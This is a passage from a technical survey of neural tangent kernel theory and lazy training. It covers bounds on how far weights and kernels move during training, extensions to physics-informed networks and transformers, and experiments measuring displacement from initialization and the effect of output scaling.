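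$$\|w_{\text{end}}-w_0\| \ge \frac{|f(w_0;x)-y|}{\sup_w\|\nabla f(w;x)\|} .$$

The same argument works for all training examples together, with the norm of the residual in the numerator and the norm of the Jacobian in the denominator. It needs an upper bound on the gradient only within the ball, so it applies to a deep network even though the gradient is unbounded over all possible weights. If the final weights lie outside the ball, they have moved farther than its radius, $C/\sqrt m$, and if they lie inside, the lemma gives a displacement of at least $\|r_0\|/(\kappa\sqrt m)$. In both cases, the displacement is at least of order $1/\sqrt m$ in the standard parameterization and of order 1 in the NTK parameterization.

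The initial error does not usually vanish as m grows. When m is large, the initial output on a given input is approximately normal with a fixed standard deviation s, so it falls within s/100 of the target with probability at most about 0.8%.

In the example, an initial residual of length 1 requires a displacement of at least 0.00087 at a width of 331,776. The sharper gradient-flow argument gives an upper bound of 0.0043, less than five times the lower bound. The lower bound applies to every training method that fits the data.

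The kernel drift has no such lower bound. A model that is linear in its weights has to move them just as far to fit its targets, but its kernel stays constant. The drift in a real network may therefore shrink faster than $1/\sqrt m$, as it does in the one-hidden-layer tanh network with random output signs.

### What "high probability" hides

The theorem holds with high probability for a fixed data set and depth as the width grows. The constants κ, $R_0$ and λ depend on the data, and κ and λ also depend on the depth. A smaller failure probability requires a larger $R_0$ and a larger minimum width. The proof uses the fact that the initial kernel converges to its limit, but not how fast, so it shows that a sufficient width exists without giving a way to calculate it.

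The visible part of the threshold already grows quickly with the number of examples. Since κ grows like √N, and $R_0$ does too if each output starts with an error of ordinary size, the condition becomes

$$m \gtrsim \frac{N^4}{\lambda^4}$$

at fixed depth, and λ can only stay the same or fall as examples are added. If N grows in proportion to m, the condition eventually fails. The sharper argument for gradient flow reduces the requirement to $N^2/\lambda^2$, which fails in the same way.

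The dependence on depth is worse. For ten tanh layers, the factor is $3^{10}$, and its sixth power is about 4 × 10²⁸. The sharper argument involves only the square of this factor, about 3.5 billion.

A computer-checked version of the argument shows how large these numbers are when no constant is left out. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, wrote the proof for a two-layer tanh network in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. The network uses the NTK parameterization and gradient flow, and its biases stay fixed. Hidden neurons start in identical pairs with output weights +1 and −1, so the initial output is exactly zero and the initial residual is minus the vector of targets y. For inputs of length at most 1, no neuron's weights move by more than

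$$\frac{12\sqrt N\,\|y\|}{\lambda\sqrt m} .$$

The width required by Zhu's drift condition also grows like $N^4/\lambda^4$. For 16 random inputs in eight dimensions, with targets of typical size 1 and a failure probability of 1%, λ was between 0.048 and 0.066 and the required width was between 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and 5.4 × 10¹⁵. For 32 inputs in 16 dimensions, the required width rose to between 10¹⁶ and 5.5 × 10¹⁶. Nearly all of this width is needed to control the drift, since a few hundred million neurons were enough to bring the initial kernel close to its limit. The result assumes that λ is positive, which Lean did not check, and Zhu estimated the values of λ numerically.

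The formal proof also required an explicit choice of how to measure movement. The linearized model's error can be bounded by half the Hessian's norm times the squared displacement. This bound is of order $1/\sqrt m$ whether movement is measured by Euclidean length or by the neuron that moves most, as long as the Hessian's norm is defined with the same measure. With the second measure, the Hessian's norm is of order $\sqrt m$, but by Zhu's own theorem no neuron moves more than order $1/\sqrt m$, so the bound is of order $\sqrt m\times(1/\sqrt m)^2 = 1/\sqrt m$. Zhu instead combines this Hessian norm with a movement bound of order 1 and concludes that the second measure fails.

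### Networks that solve differential equations

The induction uses only two facts about the architecture, that its initial kernel converges to a positive definite limit and that its Jacobian satisfies the Lipschitz lemma. According to Lee and colleagues, the theorem extends to any model with these two properties. Most of the work in extending it is proving that the new model has them.

Lyu (2026) did this for two-layer physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) in *Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs*. A PINN learns to satisfy a differential equation and its initial and boundary conditions at sampled points. Each entry of the residual is the error in one constraint, and the tangent kernel has one row per constraint instead of one per training example.

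Lyu proved that the limiting kernel is positive definite exactly when the constraints are linearly independent. For constraints on derivatives at single points, one can check this before training by computing the rank of a small matrix for each point. If the same constraint appears twice with different targets, no network can satisfy both, so training cannot bring the loss to zero.

The guarantee covers linear constraints and full-batch gradient descent on all the weights. The activation function must be smooth and not a polynomial, and the initial weights must come from a bounded distribution, with output weights that average zero. These conditions exclude ReLU and normally distributed weights. If the network is wide enough and the learning rate small enough, the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays at or above half its limiting value, the loss shrinks geometrically, and each neuron moves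 by at most order $1/\sqrt m$.

Lyu's proof tracks the smallest singular value of the Jacobian instead of the change in the whole kernel, so its main width condition contains $1/\lambda^3$ rather than the $1/\lambda^4$ in Lee and colleagues' condition. The sufficient widths are still enormous, ranging from 9.3 × 10¹⁶ to 4.5 × 10³¹ for eleven test problems, while the widest network Lyu trained had 16,384 neurons. The loss nevertheless fell in all 770 training runs on these problems. At every width above 16, the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stayed above half its reference value at every checkpoint.

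Networks with more hidden layers are an open case, as are nonlinear equations. The proof requires each constraint to be a sum of separate contributions from the neurons. A constraint that contains a product such as $u\,\partial u/\partial x$ does not have this form, because its gradient depends on the network's current output.

### Transformers

A transformer processes a sequence of vectors called tokens. Its attention layers replace each token with a weighted average of tokens, where the weights depend on the tokens' content. Feed-forward layers then transform each token separately. Residual connections add each layer's input to its output.

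*On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent on the squared loss converges at a geometric rate for a transformer with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. The result holds when the initial weight matrices have full rank and satisfy several inequalities, and the learning rate is small enough. The model has no layer normalization, which real transformers use to keep the sizes of their activations steady.

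Like Lee and colleagues' bound, their bound on the distance from the initial weights to the final ones is a limit on the gradients times the initial error, divided by a quantity that plays the role of λ. They do not work out how this bound changes as the network gets wider, so they do not show that the movement shrinks. The result explains one benefit of residual connections. If attention gives every token equal weight, all tokens receive the same average, so the matrix of attention outputs has rank one and the guaranteed rate of convergence drops to zero. Adding each token's original vector back can restore the rank.

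Yang (2025), in *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law*, treats transformers with any number L of layers under squared loss and gradient flow. Here m is the width of the feed-forward layers, S the length of the sequence and d the number of entries in each token. The theorem assumes that every layer's kernel is positive definite at initialization, multiplies the attention scores by $1/\sqrt m$ and scales each layer's contribution by a small factor ω. The width must be at least of order

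$$\frac{N^3S^5e^{cd}}{\omega^6\lambda^6\delta^3L^2}$$

for some constant c. Yang then concludes that the loss shrinks exponentially and that the input weights of each feed-forward neuron move by at most order $1/(\sqrt m\,\omega\lambda L)$.

Deeper transformers need more width, although Yang takes the factor L² in the denominator as a sign that they need less. Because ω has to shrink like 1/L, $\omega^6$ contributes a factor of L⁶ to the required width. After dividing by L², the width still has to grow like L⁴, even if λ does not change.

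The scaling of the attention scores also leaves a very wide model with little ability to select among tokens. With token size fixed, scores multiplied by $1/\sqrt m$ approach zero as the network widens, so each token attends almost equally to itself and all earlier tokens. The weights that determine the scores move too little during training to change this.

The lower bound on displacement also restricts when the $1/\sqrt m$ rate can hold. Yang multiplies the transformer's whole output by a factor ε, and for the results on generalization sets it to about one over the number of parameters. The gradients shrink by the same factor, so fitting targets of ordinary size requires a displacement proportional to 1/ε. Yang's movement bound does not contain ε because the proof uses the squared length of a gradient, which is proportional to ε², in place of the length, which is proportional to ε. The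 $1/\sqrt m$ rate is therefore possible if ε stays fixed as the network widens, but not if ε shrinks like one over the number of parameters.

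## Trained networks measured: how movement varies with width and data

Lee and colleagues tested their bounds on ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 MNIST images. Every network used the NTK parameterization, a learning rate of 1.0 and 131,072 steps of gradient descent, so only the width varied.

The relative displacement of the input and output matrices fell like 1/√m, and that of the matrices between hidden layers fell like 1/m, as expected from the matrices' initial lengths. The kernel drift fell at close to 1/m, faster than the 1/√m rate the theorem guarantees. Increasing the width from 100 to 10,000 gives a tenfold reduction at the 1/√m rate and a hundredfold reduction at the 1/m rate.

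The faster rate affects which linear model best predicts a real network. Because the initial weights are random, a network's initial kernel differs from the infinite-width kernel by an amount of order 1/√m. In a wide network this difference is larger than the drift during training, so a prediction based on the network's own initial kernel should be the better one. Lee and colleagues confirmed this for a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons, trained on 256 CIFAR-10 images. (CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.)

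### Why the kernel drifts less than the bound allows

In the tanh network with one hidden layer and random output signs $v_i$, the drift stays below the bound because the neurons' effects on the kernel largely cancel. A short calculation shows that this cancellation survives training. For a single training input x = 1, the kernel is $K=\frac1m\sum_i\varphi'(w_i)^2$. Under gradient flow each weight moves at the rate $-r\,v_i\varphi'(w_i)/\sqrt m$, so

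$$\frac{dK}{dt} = -r\,K^{(3)}, \qquad K^{(3)} = \frac{2}{m^{3/2}}\sum_{i=1}^m v_i\,\varphi'(w_i)^2\varphi''(w_i).$$

At initialization the terms mostly cancel, so $K^{(3)}$ is of order 1/m instead of 1/√m.

Training could undo this cancellation, because the direction in which each weight moves depends on its own sign. To see how quickly, write $g = (\varphi')^2\varphi''$ and differentiate again:

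$$\frac{dK^{(3)}}{dt} = -r\,K^{(4)}, \qquad K^{(4)} = \frac{2}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^m \varphi'(w_i)\,g'(w_i).$$

The signs drop out because $v_i^2=1$, so these terms need not cancel. But there are only m of them, and the prefactor is of order 1/m², so $K^{(4)}$ is at most of order 1/m. $K^{(3)}$ is therefore still of order 1/m after any fixed training time.

Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, proved that deep networks follow the same pattern. The kernel's rate of change depends on a third-order kernel, whose rate of change depends on a fourth-order one, and so on without end. They showed that, with high probability,

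$$\Big|\frac{dK_{ik}}{dt}\Big| \le \text{constant}\times\frac{(1+t)(\log m)^c}{m}$$

for every entry of the kernel, up to a time that grows almost as fast as √m. For a fixed data set with a positive smallest eigenvalue, the time needed to reach a given training error does not grow with width. The drift up to that point is therefore of order 1/m, apart from logarithms. Any later drift is negligible in a wide network, because the residual is exponentially small by the end of Huang and Yau's time window, and Lee and colleagues' theorem then leaves the weights almost no distance to travel.

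Huang and Yau's proof requires gradient flow on the squared loss, the NTK parameterization and an activation function with many bounded derivatives. Every small group of training inputs must also be linearly independent. Under these conditions, they reduce the sufficient width to order $(N/\lambda)^3$, up to logarithms, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel. They also show that the chain of equations, cut off after p levels for even p, predicts the network's outputs at a fixed time with an error of order $m^{-p/2}$.

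Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, reached the 1/m rate by a different route, which applies to more networks but rests on a conjecture. The conjecture concerns averages, over the random initial weights, of products of network outputs and their derivatives. Draw a dot for each factor in the product, and join two dots if the product sums over a weight with respect to which both factors are differentiated. If there are k dots in total, forming $n_e$ connected groups of even size and $n_o$ of odd size, the average is at most of order

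$$m^{\,n_e + n_o/2 - k/2}.$$

The tangent kernel has two factors joined together, so its exponent is 1 − 1 = 0 and its average stays finite. Its rate of change contains a product of four factors, three joined together and one on its own. These form two odd-sized groups, so the exponent is 1 − 2 = −1.

Dyer and Gur-Ari proved the conjecture for networks with linear activations, for ReLU networks when all inputs are equal, and for smooth networks with one hidden layer. For other networks they relied on numerical tests. They tested networks with three hidden layers and widths from 128 to 8,192, using 1,000 random initializations at each width. The kernel's initial rate of change scaled with width to a fitted power of −0.98 for linear networks, −1.03 for ReLU and −1.01 for tanh. Predicting later drift from this rate requires two more assumptions, that the kernel is an analytic function of time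 and that its Taylor series in time can be combined with the large-width limit. They also trained networks for 1,024 steps on 1,000 images from each of two MNIST classes, and the average change in one randomly chosen kernel entry fitted 1/m well. Their argument extends to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025) develops similar diagrams into rules for calculating finite-width corrections to the kernels of fully connected networks.

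The 1/m rate has therefore been proved for deep smooth networks but is still a conjecture, though a well-tested one, for deep ReLU networks, including those in Lee and colleagues' main experiment. With ReLU, the drift in a single network may shrink more slowly than the average over many networks. If the roughly √m neurons that switch on or off for a given input change a kernel entry in random directions, their net effect is about $\sqrt{\sqrt m}/m = m^{-3/4}$. At m = 10,000, about 100 neurons switch, with the net effect of about 10 switching in the same direction, or 0.1% of the neurons. Chaudhari and Moura measured almost exactly this exponent in their ReLU networks with trainable biases.

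### Real networks beside their linearized models

If a network's kernel drifts little, the network should train like its linearized model. Lee and colleagues tested this on a wide residual network, which is a convolutional network with residual connections. Theirs had 1,024 channels in every layer. They trained the network and its linearized model separately on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Both runs used the squared loss and the NTK parameterization. They used SGD with a learning rate of 1.0, batches of eight images and momentum of 0.9, which adds 0.9 times the previous step to each new one.

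The two models' outputs on individual training and test images stayed close, as did their loss and accuracy curves. The theorem does not cover this experiment, which used ReLU and random batches. The network is also far narrower than the proof would suggest, since N⁴ is about 6 × 10¹⁸ for 50,000 examples. The result shows that linear behaviour is possible at practical widths, but it applies only to this architecture and training procedure.

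In smaller experiments, Lee and colleagues varied the width of fully connected, convolutional and residual networks and measured the root-mean-square difference between the final outputs of each network and its linearized model. The difference shrank as the networks became wider. They also trained the fully connected networks on sets of 32 to 4,096 examples, and the difference grew with the number of examples. They conclude that a wider network can compensate for a larger data set.

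The bounds show the same trend. If λ is fixed, the bound on the difference per training example grows like N²/√m, because both κ and the initial residual grow like √N. Doubling the data would then require 16 times the width to keep the bound the same.

### Distance from initialization

Some of the most detailed measurements of how far weights move came from researchers studying why networks with far more weights than training examples still predict well on new data. If training only reaches weights near their initial values, the set of functions it can produce may be much smaller than the number of weights suggests.

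Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, studied ReLU networks with four hidden layers. Both teams used the standard parameterization, which omits the extra factor of 1/√m, but did not shrink the learning rate in proportion to 1/m. Many of the runs used cross-entropy, a classification loss that keeps falling as the output for the correct class increases relative to the others. Because this loss has no minimum at finite weights, the displacement depends on when training stops.

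| Experiment | Data and loss | Optimizer | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues, widths 8 to 32,768 | MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), cross-entropy | SGD, batches of 64, momentum 0.9, learning rate 0.01 for MNIST and 0.001 for the others | Loss of 0.01, or 1,000 passes through the data |
| Nagarajan and Kolter, first setting | MNIST, cross-entropy | SGD | Correct output ahead by at least 10 on 99% of examples |
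| Nagarajan and Kolter, second setting | MNIST, squared loss | SGD, batches of 64, momentum 0.9, learning rate 0.01 | Loss below 0.001 |
| Nagarajan and Kolter, third setting | CIFAR-10, squared loss | SGD, batches of 64, learning rate 0.5 | Loss below 0.02 |

Neyshabur and colleagues found that the total displacement of the hidden layer fell as the width m grew. The movement per neuron therefore fell faster than 1/√m, the rate at which it would fall if the total displacement were constant. The norm of the layer's weight matrix still eventually increased, because the norm of the initial weights grows with the number of neurons.

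They also measured the angle between each neuron's initial and final weight vectors. The two were almost perpendicular in small networks and almost aligned in large ones. If a neuron's movement is perpendicular to its initial vector, a relative displacement of 10 gives an angle of 84° and one of 0.1 gives 6°. So training had largely overwritten the random weights of the narrow networks but not those of the wide ones.

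The output layer's displacement also fell as width increased, but it remained nearly as large as the norm of the trained weights. Neyshabur and colleagues take this as a sign that the initial values mattered little in that layer. The theory for the standard parameterization, however, predicts a relative displacement of order 1/√m for this layer.

In Nagarajan and Kolter's deeper networks, the total displacement mostly stayed constant or fell as the width m increased, though it occasionally rose logarithmically at very large widths. The initial weight vector has length of order √m, so if the displacement stays constant, the relative displacement falls like 1/√m.

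A constant displacement would fit the theory of lazy training in the NTK parameterization, but in the standard parameterization it is large enough to change the gradient by an amount comparable to the gradient's own length. Nagarajan and Kolter's result therefore shows that wide networks move relatively little, but not that their kernels stay constant.

### More examples, more movement

The displacement in these experiments grew with the training set size $N$, typically between $N^{0.25}$ and $N^{0.4}$, so ten times as many examples increased the distance by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, later found growth of at least $N^{0.4}$ for networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST. They trained on one example at a time with a learning rate of 0.1 and cross-entropy loss, again until the correct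 output exceeded every other output by at least 10 on 99% of examples. The distance also grew by at least $N^{0.3}$ when they trained on the squared loss until it averaged 0.05.

The linearized model leads us to expect some growth. Its training ends at the weight vector nearest the initial weights that fits all the data. An additional example can only rule out some of the fits, so the distance to the nearest one never falls. If every new example had a gradient perpendicular to all the earlier ones and the same initial error, the squared displacement would be proportional to N and the displacement to √N. If the model already predicted a new example correctly, that example would require no further movement. The measured exponents lie between these two cases.

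Fitting a wrong label should then move the weights farther than fitting a correct one, because the other examples do not help to predict the wrong label. Nagarajan and Kolter found this too when they replaced some of the labels with random ones. The distance grew with the share of random labels, and more steeply for larger training sets.

But part of the movement is unrelated to fitting the data. For a given training set, smaller batches led to larger displacements, perhaps because their gradients are noisier. Nagarajan and Kolter also trained networks from the same initial weights on the same examples in a different order. The distance between the resulting weights grew with the number of examples N as fast as the distance from initialization did. In a linearized model trained to zero squared loss, the order would not matter, because every run that converges ends at the same weights, the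 ones nearest initialization that fit the data. The order did matter in these networks, although some dependence on it would also arise from stopping cross-entropy training once the correct class leads by a finite margin.

### Transformers and language models

Recent measurements on language models show much larger movement. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) tracks the relative Euclidean distance of both the weights and the hidden activations from their initial values, for models trained with Adam and several other optimizers. Both distances became large, which the paper presents as evidence against lazy training. The activations are stronger evidence than the weights because a linear model can have a large relative weight displacement if its initial weights are small, but in lazy training each hidden activation changes only by order 1/√m.

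*Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) reports that the self-attention matrices of models first trained on synthetic grammars or music changed by about 34%, averaged over layers, when the models were then trained on language. The matrices changed more in models that started from random weights.

Such figures are hard to compare with the theorems when the networks were trained with Adam. In the theorems, individual weights in a wide network move little because their gradients are small. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so a weight with a tiny gradient can move as far per step as one with a large gradient.

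*Sign Lock-In* (2026) trained a transformer with 12 blocks and width 256 on synthetic sequences with cross-entropy loss, using Adam for 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003. If the initial weights have variance 1/m, their typical size is 0.0625, and about 200 full-sized steps in one direction would move a weight that far. Even 5,000 such steps in random directions would move it by about 0.02, a third of its initial size.

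*Sign Lock-In* measures movement by the share of weights whose sign differs from the initial one, and mainly claims that most random initial signs persist. Most signs can persist even when the weights move substantially. If the initial weights and their movements are independent normal random numbers, a relative displacement of 34% flips only about 10% of the signs, and one of 100% flips 25%. A weight can also grow tenfold without changing sign.

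The spread of the weights is another indirect measure. *Weight Initialization and Variance Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that, in a GPT-2-style language model, the standard deviation of the attention weights grew quickly early in training in the lower layers and more slowly in the upper ones. By the triangle inequality, a weight matrix whose length doubles has a relative displacement of at least 100%. However, a matrix can also change completely and keep the same spread.

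Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, also moves weights away from their initial values. With a decay of 0.1 and a constant learning rate of 0.001, it would shrink a weight that receives no gradient by 63% over 10,000 steps. A large relative displacement in a model trained this way is therefore partly due to the decay.

*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) examines how movement depends on width by training transformers with six blocks at widths of 256, 1,024 and 4,096, or 30 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models use the standard initialization and AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, here set to 0.1. Each trains on about 1.4 billion tokens with a single tuned learning rate. The paper measures movement by its effect on the activations. The effect of training the input embeddings and the normalization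 layers vanishes as the models get wider. But under cross-entropy loss, the hidden layers can keep learning features at a rate that does not fall with width, so the standard initialization alone does not make a wide transformer lazy.

Direct measurements of the tangent kernel are rarer, because each of its entries requires gradients with respect to every weight. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracks the kernel of a vision transformer on ten fixed training points over 800 epochs. The Frobenius distance from the kernel to a fixed reference kernel fell sharply in the first 50 epochs and then stayed near zero, and from epoch 219 onward the kernel looked the same at every checkpoint. The paper emphasizes how quickly the kernel settles, but the fall in distance also means that the kernel must have started well away from the reference and changed substantially before it stabilized,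 whereas lazy training requires a nearly constant kernel from the first step.

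## A model whose output is multiplied by a large constant

The smallest two-layer network, $f = uv$, is far from lazy when both weights start at 1 and the target is 4, because its kernel quadruples during training. Widening the network fixes this, but so does scaling up its output, which adds no weights. Subtracting the initial output and multiplying by a constant α gives the model $\alpha(uv-1)$, which is trained to output 3. At α = 1, this is the original problem. At larger α, the product $uv$ only has to rise by 3/α, and both weights end at $\sqrt{1+3/\alpha}$.

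| α | Final value of each weight | Displacement | Displacement of linearized model | Relative kernel drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 2.12 | 300% |
| 10 | 1.14 | 0.198 | 0.212 | 30% |
| 100 | 1.015 | 0.0211 | 0.0212 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 1.0015 | 0.00212 | 0.00212 | 0.3% |

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that the weights of essentially any smooth model stay close to their initial values when its output is multiplied by a large constant, provided its initial output is zero. They attribute this to the model's scale, which is often chosen implicitly, rather than to its number of weights.

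### Why the movement falls like 1/α

Let $f(w)$ be the vector of training outputs, with $f(w_0)=0$, and let $y$ be the targets. Chizat and colleagues train $\alpha f$ on the loss divided by α², which for the squared loss is

$$F(w) = \frac{1}{2\alpha^2}\|\alpha f(w)-y\|^2 = \tfrac12\Big\|f(w)-\frac{y}{\alpha}\Big\|^2 .$$

Multiplying the output by α multiplies the tangent kernel by α², so a learning rate that works at α = 1 would overshoot at large α. Dividing the loss by α² prevents this. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) recommends the equivalent step of dividing the learning rate by α². In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) divided the last layer by a constant γ, which plays the role of 1/α. They found the same rule, with the best learning rate proportional to γ² when γ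 was small.

A short argument bounds the movement over a fixed training time T. Under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights, so the integral of the squared speed is at most the initial loss, $\|y\|^2/(2\alpha^2)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\|w_T-w_0\| \le \sqrt{T}\,\Big(\int_0^T\Big\|\frac{dw}{dt}\Big\|^2dt\Big)^{1/2} \le \frac{\|y\|}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac T2}.$$

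The number of weights does not appear, and the loss need not be convex.

The general theorem of Chizat and colleagues also compares the model with its linearized version. It assumes that the Jacobian is locally Lipschitz and that the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs is Lipschitz. Over any fixed training time T, the weights move at most a constant times 1/α from their initial values. The two models' weights differ by at most a constant times 1/α², and their outputs by at most a constant times 1/α. In general, these constants can grow exponentially with T, but for the squared loss the bound on the difference in outputs grows only like T².

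A version for all time needs the model to be able to fit every small change in the targets. Suppose the smallest singular value σ of the initial Jacobian $J_0$ is positive, and let ℓ be the Lipschitz constant of the Jacobian. For the squared loss, the theorem requires

$$\alpha > \frac{32\,\ell\,\|J_0\|\,\|y\|}{\sigma^3} .$$

The residual then shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\sigma^2t/4}$, and the displacement always stays below a constant times 1/α. The argument is the same as for wide networks, with σ/2 as the lower bound on the smallest singular value. In the example with two weights, the condition is α > 48, but gradient flow also fits the target at α = 1. Chizat and colleagues prove the result for any strongly convex loss, with a factor that depends on how much the curvature of the loss varies.

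Training can be lazy even in a model with too few weights to fit its data. If the rank of the Jacobian is constant near $w_0$ and the loss is strongly convex, then for every large enough α, gradient flow converges at a geometric rate to a local minimum near the initial weights. There may be a better minimum farther away that lazy training will not reach.

The assumption of zero initial output matters because if $f(w_0)$ is not zero, the initial error $\alpha f(w_0)-y$ grows with α, and to cancel it the weights have to move a distance that does not shrink as α grows. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, found that training failed to converge at large α unless they subtracted the initial output. The paired neurons in Zhu's formal proof also make the initial output zero.

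These theorems concern gradient flow. *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime* (2025) extends the analysis to a continuous-time model of stochastic gradient descent.

### A criterion for lazy training

Training is lazy only if the loss falls a lot before the Jacobian changes much. Chizat and colleagues quantify this by comparing the relative changes in the loss and the Jacobian over one gradient step with a small learning rate η.

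The step has length $\eta\|\nabla F\|$ and reduces the loss by about $\eta\|\nabla F\|^2$, a relative change of

$$\frac{\eta\,\|\nabla F\|^2}{F}.$$

Let $\|D^2f\|$ be the size of the model's second derivative, meaning the fastest rate at which the Jacobian can change per unit of distance. The relative change in the Jacobian is then at most

$$\frac{\eta\,\|\nabla F\|\,\|D^2f\|}{\|J\|}.$$

For the squared loss, $F=\tfrac12\|r\|^2$ and $\nabla F = J^\top r$, which has length about $\|J\|\,\|r\|$. Dividing the second relative change by the first and dropping a factor of ½ gives

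$$\kappa = \|f(w_0)-y\|\;\frac{\|D^2f(w_0)\|}{\|J(w_0)\|^2} .$$

This κ is unrelated to the constant in the Lipschitz lemma. Training is lazy if κ is much smaller than 1. For the scaled model $\alpha f$, the second derivative grows like α and the squared Jacobian norm like α², so κ falls like 1/α as long as the initial error stays bounded. In the example with two weights, the initial error is 3, and the unscaled model has a second derivative of norm 1 and a squared Jacobian norm of 2, so κ = 1.5/α. The relative kernel drift in the table is exactly twice this.

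The approximation $\|J^\top r\|\approx\|J\|\,\|r\|$ is exact for one output but optimistic for many, since $J^\top r$ can be as short as $\sigma\|r\|$. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, give a condition that accounts for this. If ℓ again bounds how fast the Jacobian changes, then an exact fit exists close to the linearized model's solution whenever

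$$\frac{4\,\ell\,d}{\sigma} \le 1,$$

where d is the linearized model's displacement. Since d is at most $\|r_0\|/\sigma$, it is enough that $4\ell\|r_0\|/\sigma^2\le1$. This resembles κ, with the smallest singular value in place of the largest. The example satisfies the condition from α = 6 onward. The condition guarantees only that a nearby fit exists, and a separate argument has to show that gradient descent finds it.

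Larger initial weights can have the same effect as a larger α. In a ReLU network with q layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by λ multiplies the output by $\lambda^q$. Doubling the initial weights of a two-layer network therefore has the same effect on κ as setting α = 4, if the initial output stays bounded.

### How width enters

To see what κ implies for width, Chizat and colleagues consider a two-layer network

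$$f(w)=\alpha(m)\sum_{j=1}^m\phi(\theta_j),$$

where $\theta_j$ holds the weights of neuron j and the vector $\phi(\theta_j)$ holds its contributions to the N outputs. The function φ is smooth, and the neurons start independently with contributions that average zero.

At initialization the m contributions partly cancel, so the output has length of order $\sqrt m\,\alpha(m)$. The squared norm of the Jacobian adds up over neurons without cancelling and is of order $m\,\alpha(m)^2$. The second derivative treats each neuron separately, so its norm is at most of order α(m). Substituting these into κ gives, up to constants,

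$$\kappa \lesssim \frac{\big(\sqrt m\,\alpha(m)+\|y\|\big)\,\alpha(m)}{m\,\alpha(m)^2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}+\frac{\|y\|}{m\,\alpha(m)} .$$

The network becomes lazy if mα(m) grows without limit as the width m increases. This product is the size the output would have if all the neurons contributed with the same sign. It equals √m when α(m) is 1/√m, but stays at 1 when α(m) is 1/m, in which case the bound on κ does not go to zero however wide the network is. For targets of length 1 at m = 10,000, the bound is about 0.02 when α(m) is 1/√m, 0.11 when it is $m^{-3/4}$ and 1 when it is 1/m, ignoring constant factors.

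*Demystifying Lazy Training of Neural Networks from a Macroscopic Viewpoint* (Li, Luo and Zhou, 2024) proves a similar result for deep networks with certain smooth activation functions. Its measure of the model's initial scale grows like √m in the NTK parameterization, where m is the width, but the paper shows that growth like any positive power of m is enough, regardless of how the initialization divides that scale among the layers.

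Geiger and colleagues varied both α and the width in fully connected networks with three hidden layers and the NTK parameterization. They trained on 10,000 images of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, with α ranging over 11 orders of magnitude. When they rescaled the test-error curves for different widths and plotted them against √m·α, the curves coincided. This is the same product mα(m) for a network whose output factor is α/√m. Once √m·α reached about 1,000, the test error matched that of a model with its kernel frozen at initialization. A network of width 100 reaches that value at α = 100, one of width 10,000 at α = 10, and one of width 1,000,000 at α = 1.

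### Lazy and standard training on a known function

Chizat and colleagues then tested whether lazy training performs well. In their first experiments, they trained a two-layer ReLU "student" network to match the outputs of a "teacher" network with three hidden neurons, using inputs drawn uniformly from the unit sphere.

Chizat and colleagues made the student's training lazier by increasing τ, the standard deviation of its initial weights. In two dimensions, with 20 neurons and 15 training points, the student's neurons lined up with the teacher's three when τ was small. When τ was large, they hardly moved, though the student still reached nearly zero training loss. In 100 dimensions, with 50 neurons and 1,000 training points, the test loss rose with τ until it levelled off at the linearized model's loss. They also recorded the lowest test loss at any point in training, to check that the poor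 results did not come from training for too long.

Another experiment in 100 dimensions varied the student's width m. With an output factor of 1/√m, wider students generalized poorly, but with 1/m the test loss stayed close to zero, so width alone did not determine how well the student generalized.

The task favours networks whose neurons can move away from their initial weights, because the target depends on only three directions in the input. Misiakiewicz and Montanari also use ridge functions, which depend on a single direction, as their example of lazy training failing. It is less obvious whether tasks involving photographs favour such networks.

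### Lazy and standard training on CIFAR-10

Chizat and colleagues trained VGG-11, a convolutional network with 11 layers of weights, on CIFAR-10 with α between 1 and 10⁷, after subtracting its initial output. As α grew, accuracy dropped sharply, then leveled off. They also measured the share of ReLU neurons that were active on the same test images before and after training. This share should approach 100% as training becomes lazy.

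They next made VGG-11 eight times wider and the residual network ResNet-18 seven times wider. With α = 10⁷, the activation patterns were 100% stable, so these networks were effectively linearized.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearized | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet-18, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet-18, linearized | 55.0% | 56.7% |

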